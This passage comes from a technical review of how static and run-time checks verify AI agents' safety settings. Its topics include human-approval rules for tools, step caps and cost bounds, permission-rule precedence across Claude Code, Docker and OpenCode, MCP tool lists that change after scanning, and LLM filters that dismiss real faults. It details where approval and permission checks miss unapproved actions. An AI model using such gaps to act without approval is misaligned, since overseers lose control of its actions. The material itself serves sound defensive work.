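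The results on real Java projects varied much more. Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL warnings, which they judged to be 31 false alarms and 19 real faults. The published percentages correspond to these counts, in which the totals vary slightly, probably because some runs failed:

| Agent and model | False alarms removed | Real faults dismissed |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
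| Aider, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 30 (77%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

The abstract highlights the 93% figure, but the setup that produced it also dismissed two thirds of the real faults. Its F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for a filter that dismisses every warning.

The strongest evidence for agents as filters comes from a third test, on 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real faults. The model without an agent also dismissed one real fault but removed only 8 false alarms. It still removed only 8 when given all the files the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage came from looking for evidence step by step.

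That test contained few questions about configuration. Blocking the agent from reading configuration files did not change how many false alarms it removed, because the answers were in the source code. The two people who labelled the warnings initially disagreed on 7 of the 50, so some errors may be labelling mistakes.

Running a weaker model inside an agent can make it worse at filtering out false alarms. DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed 145 OWASP warnings on its own but kept them when it ran inside SWE-agent. There, it looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, instead of checking the reported fault, and confirmed the warning because it had found one. A prompt should therefore ask the agent to judge whether the specific warning is correct and to report any other problems separately.

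Cost is less of an obstacle. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.15 per warning, or $150 for a thousand.

### Memorised answers and unstable verdicts

A filter can score well on a public benchmark because of data leakage, where the answers are available to it in advance or can be inferred from clues, such as the order of the tools in *CatchBench*. Deshapriya and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on a benchmark and its labels. Some benchmarks also contain clues in the code. In Juliet, a collection of artificial programs that several earlier filters used, names containing "good" and "bad" can reveal which programs are faulty.

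Xiong and Zhang tested whether the models had memorised labels by giving each one only the name of an OWASP program. The models' answers were correct 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as answering "vulnerable" every time. They therefore probably had not memorised a list of names and labels, though they could still have learned patterns from the code. The C and C++ test is better protected against memorisation because the developers fixed those faults 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended.

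Deshapriya and colleagues' review also describes earlier filters that raised precision but lost real findings. One used a model called GPT-C to sort warnings about missing values. Precision rose by about 17%, but recall fell from 100% to 84%. Another kept a warning only if a second model classified the whole function as vulnerable. On one dataset, precision rose from 6% to 96% while recall fell from 47% to 41%, so the filter removed about one in eight of the faults the checker had found. In a third study, a filter dismissed 37 of 43 false alarms in real projects, but the sample contained no confirmed real faults, so the study couldn't test whether the filter would keep real findings.

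Deshapriya and colleagues labelled new sets of warnings by hand for their own test. The warnings came from PMD and SonarQube, two Java checkers, and mostly concerned code quality, such as missing comments and unexplained numbers. Three models judged the warnings with the relevant coding standard in the prompt. The best F1 on each set ranged from 0.52 to 0.96.

| Set of warnings | Accuracy of the three models | Accuracy of giving every warning the commoner label |
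|---|---:|---:|
| PMD, Stack Overflow snippets | 89–95% | 71% |
| PMD, Apache Tomcat | 61–68% | 62% |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow snippets | 88–89% | 80% |
| SonarQube, Apache Tomcat | 83–91% | 85% |

The last column follows from the share of false alarms in each set. On the Tomcat code, the models did little better than giving every warning the same answer would. The high score in the first row depends largely on one rule about missing comments, which produced 105 of the 139 warnings. On a rule that limits how far code may reach into other objects, the models were right in only 21 to 26 of 45 cases.

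Deshapriya and colleagues also ran the models five times on the same warnings and found no significant difference in accuracy between runs. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because two runs can make different mistakes and have the same accuracy. A developer would then see one warning vanish and another appear although nobody had changed the code. A team that uses a model as a filter should therefore measure how often individual verdicts change, and save each verdict with the code and model version used.

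Having several copies of a model debate a warning did not reliably prevent mistakes. In the part of the study that used 55 warnings about reaching into other objects, debate lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 64% to 33%. With o4-mini, a debate cost four times as much as a single answer.

### A test set for one approval rule

Rule authors can remove some false alarms before filtering by testing their rules on more varied examples. An author who writes one safe and one unsafe example will probably put the setting in the same place in both. A better test set includes examples with the setting in every place the framework allows, with the setting missing, and with the setting attached to the wrong tool.

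Here is such a set for the email agent in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each file contains a small agent, and the set on the right names the tools that the rule should report:

```python
CASES = {
    "approval_on_email_tool.py":     set(),
    "approval_value_in_constant.py": set(),
    "email_tool_imported.py":        set(),
    "hosted_tool_always.py":         set(),
    "no_approval.py":                {"send_email"},
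    "approval_on_read_page_only.py": {"send_email"},
    "second_tool_unapproved.py":     {"delete_file"},
    "hosted_tool_never.py":          {"send_email"},
}

for filename, expected in CASES.items():
    assert tools_reported(filename) == expected, filename
```

In the third file, the email tool has an approval setting, but the tool is defined in `tools.py`. In the sixth, the developer put the approval setting on the harmless web-reading tool. The seventh has an email tool with an approval setting and a file-deletion tool without one.

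The two faulty rules from earlier show what the set can catch. Rule A looks for approval on the agent, where the SDK doesn't accept it, and Rule B looks for the word "approval" anywhere in the agent's file:

| Case | Correct result | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on the email tool | No finding | False alarm | Correct |
| Approval value in a constant | No finding | False alarm | Correct |
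| Approved tool imported from another file | No finding | False alarm | False alarm |
| Hosted tool set to `"always"` | No finding | False alarm | Correct |
| No approval | `send_email` | Reports the agent | Reports the file |
| Approval on the wrong tool | `send_email` | Reports the agent | Missed |
| Second tool without approval | `delete_file` | Reports the agent | Missed |
| Hosted tool set to `"never"` | `send_email` | Reports the agent | Missed |

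The test checks both whether a rule reports something and which tool the finding names. Rule A passes none of the eight cases, and Rule B passes three. Without the check on the tool name, both rules would pass four, but Rule A's four would be accidental hits.

A complete set would also cover local MCP servers, agents that serve as tools for other agents, and approval functions that depend on the content of a call. It would need new files for each framework, because frameworks differ in where they allow approval to be set. Running each example with a fake email tool and a scripted model that always tries to send a message can check the expected answers. If the run pauses, the approval works. These runs would also show what a default is where the documentation is unclear, and repeating them after each framework update would show when a default has changed.

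Liu's planted faults correspond to the fifth case alone, so a checker could pass that test perfectly and still fail most of the others.

### Altered programs that should get the same result

Writing such examples by hand takes time, and rule writers may overlook the arrangements their rules can't handle. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate examples for five established Java checkers. The system reads a rule's documentation and writes a short program containing the fault the rule should detect. It then writes a test to confirm the fault and changes the program in ways that shouldn't affect its behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs. It runs the checker on both versions to see whether the results agree, as they should. This method, called metamorphic testing, can be used even when the tester doesn't know every correct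 answer.

In one example, SpotBugs correctly warned that a calculation could produce a negative number where the programmer expected a positive one. The warning disappeared after the system added a `switch` statement that had no effect on the result.

Nnorom and colleagues found 64 faults in the checkers' rules. In 43 cases, a checker found the original problem but missed it in at least one altered version. In the other 21, it missed both the original and an altered version.

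| Checker | Rules tested | Faults found |
|---|---:|---:|
| SpotBugs | 199 | 28 |
| SonarQube | 173 | 18 |
| PMD | 125 | 8 |
| ErrorProne | 177 | 6 |
| Infer | 26 | 4 |

The checkers' developers had fixed two of the faults and confirmed three more when the paper appeared. The others were still awaiting a reply.

The method also produces many false alarms. Across all five models and five checkers, it reported 330 suspected faults. The researchers confirmed 85 (26%), including some that more than one model found. Often the generated program didn't contain the intended problem, so the checker was right not to report it. Someone who knows the rule still has to read the results.

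Every original program in this study was faulty, so the study could reveal only missed problems. To find false alarms, a tester would change a safe agent in ways that keep it safe, such as moving the approved email tool to another file or storing the tool list in a variable. If a warning appears, the rule can no longer find the setting. The tester should also remove the approval and check that a warning appears, because a rule that never gives a warning would pass every test on safe programs.

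### Suppressions and baselines

Even a well-tested rule will raise some alarms that a team wants to hide. Agent Audit lets developers ignore a rule in part of a project. An entry adapted from the README looks like this:

```yaml
ignore:
  - rule_id: AGENT-003
    paths: ["auth/**"]
    reason: "The login service contacts our identity provider"
```

The reason describes one connection, but the entry covers every file in the `auth` folder. If a colleague later adds code there that sends users' data to a different address, the entry will also hide any warning from the same rule. The entry has no end date and doesn't name the approved address. A narrower entry would hide only one finding about one address, so a new address would trigger the warning again.

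A baseline hides many findings at once. The team saves the scanner's current results, and later scans report only findings that aren't in the saved list. Agent Audit can also make an automated build fail only when a new finding appears. A team can start using the scanner without working through hundreds of old warnings, and developers mostly see warnings about code they have just changed. But the baseline hides real faults along with false alarms. If 100 old findings have a precision of 60%, saving them without review hides 60 real faults.

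Baselines also have to decide when two findings are the same, and each method fails in its own way:

| Findings match if they share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Rule, file and line number | A new line higher up moves old findings, which then return as new |
| Rule and file | A second fault of the same kind in that file stays hidden |
| Rule and agent | A new unapproved tool on the same agent stays hidden |
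| Rule, tool and the tool's settings | A change elsewhere in the project can make the tool dangerous without a new finding |

The last method is the safest of the four for an approval rule, but it still misses changes in how people use a tool. Suppose an agent can read a whole folder without asking, and the team accepts the warning because the folder contains only public documents. If someone later stores customer contracts there, the finding still matches the baseline because the agent's code and settings haven't changed.

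Saved verdicts from a language model can go stale in the same way. In the encryption example, SWE-agent dismissed the warning because a properties file selected a strong method. If a developer later changes that file to select a weak one, the flagged line stays the same, and a baseline that checks only that line will keep hiding a warning that is now correct. To prevent this, the filter would have to save the names and contents of the files it relied on and judge the warning again when any of them changes. Regular scans without the baseline would also catch such cases, if someone is assigned to read the results.

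## What can a check establish before an agent runs?

A static check can read a setting only if its value is already fixed when the check runs. *CatchBench* treats everything before an agent's first action as one stage of evidence, but settings become fixed at several points in that period, and some only later:

| When the value becomes fixed | Example | Can a static check read it? |
|---|---|---|
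| In the source | `max_turns=8` in the call that starts the run | Yes |
| At installation | The default step cap in the installed framework version | Only if the project pins the version and the checker knows its defaults |
| At start-up | A step cap in an environment variable | It can read the variable's name and any fallback value |
| On connection to a tool server | The tools that the server offers | It can read the server's address and any list of permitted tools in the code |
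| At each model reply | The recipient of an email | No |

A later stage can replace a value from an earlier one, so a value that a check reads in the source is certain only if nothing later can change it.

### Secrets and unreachable agents

Before an agent runs, a check can establish that a password or key written in the code is exposed, because the exposure doesn't depend on what happens when the agent starts. Deleting the line doesn't fix this, because the version history keeps the old text. The check can't establish whether the key still works, which only the service that issued it can confirm.

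A check can also prove that an agent will never run, provided the code declares the whole workflow. Dev Leader's *NDLRMAF022* describes such a rule for agents written in C#. Its example contains these declarations:

```text
entry: PlannerAgent
PlannerAgent → ReviewerAgent
QaAgent      → ReviewerAgent
```

The rule follows the arrows from `PlannerAgent` and stops at `ReviewerAgent` without reaching `QaAgent`, so `QaAgent` can never receive a task. The developer probably meant the planner to hand its work to `QaAgent` first. The finding holds whatever the model replies, because the model can choose only among the declared arrows. Dev Leader suggests suppressing the warning if the workflow is still under construction.

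### What a step cap limits

Liu's lambda calculus shows what follows from a step cap. It writes an agent's loop as fixₙ e, where e is the body of the loop and n is the cap. Two rules define how the loop runs on an input v:

- fix₀ e v → v
- fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, for n > 0

With a cap of 0, the loop returns its input. Otherwise it runs the body once and gives the body a loop whose cap is one lower, which the body may use to continue. If L(n) is the largest possible number of passes with a cap of n, then L(0) = 0 and L(n) ≤ 1 + L(n − 1), so L(n) ≤ n. A cap of 20 therefore allows at most 20 passes, even if the model's output never ends the loop.

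The proof assumes that every call to a model or tool eventually returns and that each pass continues the loop at most once. An ordinary agent loop meets the second condition, but the calculus's types don't enforce it. If a body continued the loop twice, the recurrence would be L(n) = 1 + 2L(n − 1), which gives 2ⁿ − 1 passes, or more than a million for a cap of 20. An agent that can start two copies of itself on each pass, each with a cap one lower, would behave like this.

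Liu derives a limit on cost from the limit on passes, n. If no outside call costs more than c, the loop costs at most n × c. With a cap of 20 passes and a price of $0.01 per call, that is $0.20. But Liu counts only one outside call per pass in this proof, and a pass normally contains a call to the model and then a call to a tool. Liu counts both in the table of test runs, so a cap of 20 allows 40 calls and a cost of $0.40. The agent in that test made 15 calls.

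A more general limit is:

cost ≤ n × (m + k × t)

Here m is the highest price of a model call, t is the highest price of a tool call, and k is the largest number of tool calls in one reply. If the model can request five searches at once and every call costs $0.01, the limit rises to 20 × $0.06 = $1.20. Without a cap on k, the step cap doesn't limit the cost.

The price of a model call also tends to rise during a run, because the program resends the growing conversation each time. Suppose the first request contains 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that providers charge for) and each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. Twenty requests then contain 420,000 tokens, over ten times the 40,000 they would contain if they were all as short as the first. A safe estimate has to use the price of the longest request the program allows.

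Retries can add billable requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which lists decisions that the program around a model has to make, counts failed attempts among the requests that a provider may bill. One of its corner cases is a loop that can continue without increasing the step counter, so the agent never reaches its cap.

### Does the cap cover the loop?

A cap can work as documented and still leave an outer loop without a limit:

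```python
while not accepted:
    draft = await Runner.run(writer, request, max_turns=8)
    accepted = await judge(draft)
```

Each run of the writing agent stops after eight turns, but the `while` loop keeps starting new runs until the judge accepts the draft. A rule that checks for `max_turns` would pass this program.

Hou and colleagues built a checker, IAL-Scan, that finds repeated paths and then checks whether a cap covers the whole path. It reported 74 unbounded loops in 6,549 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68, a precision of 92%. In the six false alarms, the loop was real but had a limit that the checker failed to connect to it. For example, one agent relied on a default of three iterations, and two workflows kept their counters outside the loop body. These are misplaced anchors, which the checker was designed to avoid.

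Hou and colleagues also reviewed alerts from two methods based on language models and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known loops, a recall of 91%, but all three methods may have missed others.

### What Agentproof verifies

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, check workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's agent kit. Their program turns a workflow into a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool, a human review or a router that picks a branch, and the arrows are the permitted transitions. It then runs six checks:

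- The agent can reach every exit from the start.
- Every step it can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every step except an exit has a next step.
- Every arrow leaving a router has a condition.
- The workflow contains a human review, if the team requires one.
- Every tool step names its tools.

In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The program reports the path from the start to the draft, where the workflow gets stuck. A test with only urgent emails would not have revealed the fault.

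One review step anywhere satisfies the basic check for human review, so the check has the same weakness as a search for the word "approval" in a file. A stricter, optional check removes every human step from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches a dangerous tool, the agent can use that tool without review.

Agentproof can also check the order of steps by following the graph together with a small state machine that records what has happened so far. With 12 steps and 2 states there are at most 24 combinations, so it can examine them all. Some of these policies require less than their names suggest. As the paper defines it, "Deploy approval" (`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`) requires an approval between one deployment and the next. An agent therefore passes if it deploys first and asks afterwards, or if it deploys once and never asks. The search without human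 steps is the better test when approval has to come before deployment.

Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It reported structural faults in five workflows, all correctly, and missing human review in ten. For human review, the published precision is 75% with one false alarm, which implies only three clearly correct findings. The researchers must have considered the other six arguable and left them out of the calculation.

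The program recognises a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would mistake a step called `manager_approval` for a model call. It also doesn't yet support `interrupt_before`, an argument LangGraph developers can use to require approval, though support is planned. A developer who uses that argument correctly may therefore get a warning that the workflow has no human review.

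### False alarms from impossible paths

Agentproof follows every arrow in the graph without working out which conditions can be true together. This can produce false alarms in a program like this one, which should never pay more than $100 without approval:

```python
if amount > 100:
    approved = ask_person(amount)
if amount <= 100 or approved:
    pay(amount)
```

The two conditions give four paths if every combination of outcomes is counted. One path skips the question and then pays. A checker that ignores the conditions must treat $500 as a possible amount on this path, so it reports an unapproved payment that the program can never make.

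The general problem concerns two sets: everything the agent could really do, and everything the analyser considers.

- An over-approximation considers everything the agent could do and some things it could not. If it finds no fault, there is none of the kind it looks for. Some of its warnings may concern impossible behaviour.
- An under-approximation considers only things the agent could do, but not all of them. Its warnings are real, but it misses any fault in the behaviour it leaves out.

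An analyser can avoid both errors only if the two sets are identical. No analyser can do this for every program, because it would have to decide whether any given program ever reaches a given line, and Turing proved that no general method can decide that. An agent's real behaviour also depends on how a model will respond to text that nobody has written yet.

Many practical checkers make both kinds of error. They ignore conditions, which adds impossible paths, and fail to track values between files, which removes real ones. Even Agentproof's guarantee applies only to the graph it extracts. Xavier and colleagues tested the extraction on 27 small examples with stand-ins for the frameworks, so the graph of a more complicated project could be missing steps.

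Recorded runs may not include everything an agent can do. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes a call graph built from executions as a lower bound, because it contains only connections that some execution used. Similarly, an agent that sends no unapproved email in a thousand test runs may still be able to send one.

An analyser can remove some impossible paths without dropping real ones. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model reconstructs the context of a warning, and a sound analysis (one that leaves out no possible behaviour) decides whether the error can occur there. The researchers tested this on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real. Depending on the model, the method removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept every real bug. When the models decided alone,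 they removed more false alarms but dismissed 11 to 18 real bugs.

IAL-Scan lets a language model discard findings without such a proof. Its static stage produced the same 340 candidates in each of three runs. After the model filtered them, 68 of the confirmed loops remained in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third.

### Lucin's withheld path rule

Sometimes a checker reads the code perfectly and still can't tell whether it is risky. Consider this tool:

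```python
@tool
def read_file(name: str) -> str:
    return open(os.path.join(BASE, name)).read()
```

The function doesn't keep the agent inside the `BASE` folder, since a name such as `../private.txt` leads out of it. This may be intended in a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and needs to read any of the owner's files. But in a customer service agent that takes requests from strangers, the same function could reveal another customer's documents.

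Lucin, an open-source scanner for agents, has a rule for this fault, but its developers have left it switched off. Their collection of harmless projects contains legitimate file tools that are byte-for-byte identical to the risky pattern. A rule that checks only the function must produce the same result for both, so it either raises a false alarm on the personal assistant or misses the fault in the customer service agent.

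Lucin's developers chose to avoid the false alarms. They report no confirmed false positives in 52 real repositories, but they compare findings with a list of each project's known capabilities, so the scanner may still have given warnings there. In their test of 50 vulnerable agents, the scanner found 38 (76%) but none of the path faults. It found 19 of the 22 cases from real projects and 19 of the 28 that the developers constructed (68%).

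Withholding the rule also means the customer service team gets no prompt to check whether strangers can influence the file name, which would be useful. Lucin could instead report the function as a file tool without a folder restriction, which is true in both projects, and leave that check to the team. A better rule could also look for a source of untrusted text elsewhere in the agent. But if a container restricts access by exposing only one folder, the repository may not show that restriction.

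### Values that exist only after start-up

LangGraph's default step cap comes from a line of code that a reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes:

```python
DEFAULT_RECURSION_LIMIT = int(
    getenv("LANGGRAPH_DEFAULT_RECURSION_LIMIT", "25"))
```

A checker can read the fallback of 25, but an operator may have set the environment variable to 1,000 on the server. Searching more files in the repository won't reveal that value, though it can find settings that a developer has split between YAML and Python.

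A cap set in the code can also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, LangChain user rkauf reports setting a recursion limit of 100 in the code. It worked locally, but the deployed agent still stopped at 25. Setting the environment variable didn't help either, apparently because an empty value replaced it when the run started. This is one user's diagnosis, but it shows why checking the source can't confirm which cap will apply.

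Software that applies the floor in LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* rejects a limit below 25 and uses the next available setting or the default. A developer who writes 10 to save money would get a cap of at least 25, and a cost estimate based on the written value would be too low by a factor of at least 2.5.

The tools themselves can also depend on the environment:

```python
names = os.environ["AGENT_TOOLS"].split(",")
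agent = Agent(name="Assistant", tools=[load_tool(n) for n in names])
```

A static checker can detect that the agent gets some tools, but not which ones. If it treats every tool in the project as available, it may report risks that no real deployment has. If it treats none as available, it will miss the risk in a deployment where the operator enabled `delete_file`.

### Tool lists that change after the scan

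Tools on MCP servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared servers' first and latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Public registries don't reliably reveal changes in what a tool does. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 version changes in 8,900 servers listed in a public registry. The registry keeps versions of each server's description, package name and address, but not of its tool definitions, so its data can't show these changes.

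Registry descriptions change much less often than the tools in *MCPEvol-Bench*. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), Bharti followed a registry for 89 days. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that Bharti's study covered 19,099 servers and that the descriptions of only 8.6% ever changed. The studies used different samples, but an unchanged description is weak evidence that the tools are the same.

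Many changes to the tools a server offers are legitimate. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *MCP* gives the example of a server that offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools afterwards. Another server might detect the type of project before choosing which tools to offer.

According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026) for its July revision, a server's tool list may no longer vary from one connection to another, so a scanner and an agent that connect at the same time should see the same list. But the list can still change over time, and a dishonest server can ignore the rule. An agent's program receives notices of changes only if it opens a stream for them, according to the protocol's SDK documentation.

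### Which permission rule wins?

Suppose a coding agent has two permission rules: allow every `git` command, and ask before `git push`. Both rules match a push, so the result depends on which takes precedence. Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Docker's software for running agents applies allow rules before ask rules. OpenCode, another coding agent, uses the last matching rule in the list, according to its *Permissions* documentation.

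| Product | Result for `git push` |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks first |
| Docker | Runs without asking |
| OpenCode, with the ask rule last | Asks first |
| OpenCode, with the allow rule last | Runs without asking |

A checker that applies Claude Code's order to Docker's rules would miss an unapproved push. The opposite mistake would produce a false alarm.

The rules can also come from several files. For most Claude Code settings, a project's file overrides the user's own, but permission rules from the different files merge, according to Anthropic. A scan of the repository may therefore find no rule that allows `git push` even though the developer's personal settings contain one. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes another layer, which a company installs on each developer's machine and which ranks above the others. If that layer denies `git push`, a warning about an allow rule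 in the repository is a false alarm. In OpenCode, an agent's own rules come after the global ones, so its allow rule can undo a global ban.

Permissions can change during a run. In current versions of Claude Code, a rule the user adds while the agent is working takes effect at the next tool call.

A program that runs agents may not apply its permission rules in the intended order. One of Joshi's principles is that deny rules should come before modes, automatic checks and approval requests, so that nothing later can override them. When Joshi tested Crewroom, the author's own program for running agents, it did not follow this principle. A static check that read the rules and assumed the intended order would have given the wrong answer.

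### Checks at start-up and during a run

A program can inspect its own agent after loading the settings and connecting to its servers, but before the first call to the model:

```python
for tool in loaded_tools(agent):
    if is_risky(tool) and not needs_approval(tool):
        raise SystemExit(f"{tool.name} can run without approval")
```

This check resembles a static rule, but it runs after Python has imported the files, resolved the names and read the environment variables. It can therefore inspect the actual tool objects, which removes many of the false alarms caused by settings in other files. It still has to recognise dangerous tools and every form of approval the framework accepts.

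Agentproof also normally works from a workflow object that the project's code has already built. Building that object means running the code, which is unwise if the repository comes from a stranger. The result also applies only to the environment where the check runs. A check on a test server with two harmless tools in `AGENT_TOOLS` doesn't cover a production server with five others.

Some decisions have to wait until the agent calls a tool. *Metis* (2026) describes a gate that returns "allow", "ask" or "deny" for each call, based on the session's mode, the matching rules, the file path and the input. In planning mode, the gate blocks changes before it checks ordinary rules, so an old permission can't authorise a new edit. It can also distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger. An earlier check can't do this if the model has yet to choose the address. But the gate adds work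 to every call and covers only the execution paths that the agent takes.

Run-time checks can also detect a changed tool. *ProbeID* (2026) verifies a tool's identity just before the agent uses it. In a test where a server changed after approval, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

Such checks can also have misplaced anchors. During the *ProbeID* measurements, a file server's list of accessible folders changed because someone had altered the computer it ran on, although the server's software stayed the same. The change passed the check at the study's setting, but a more sensitive setting could have flagged the server.
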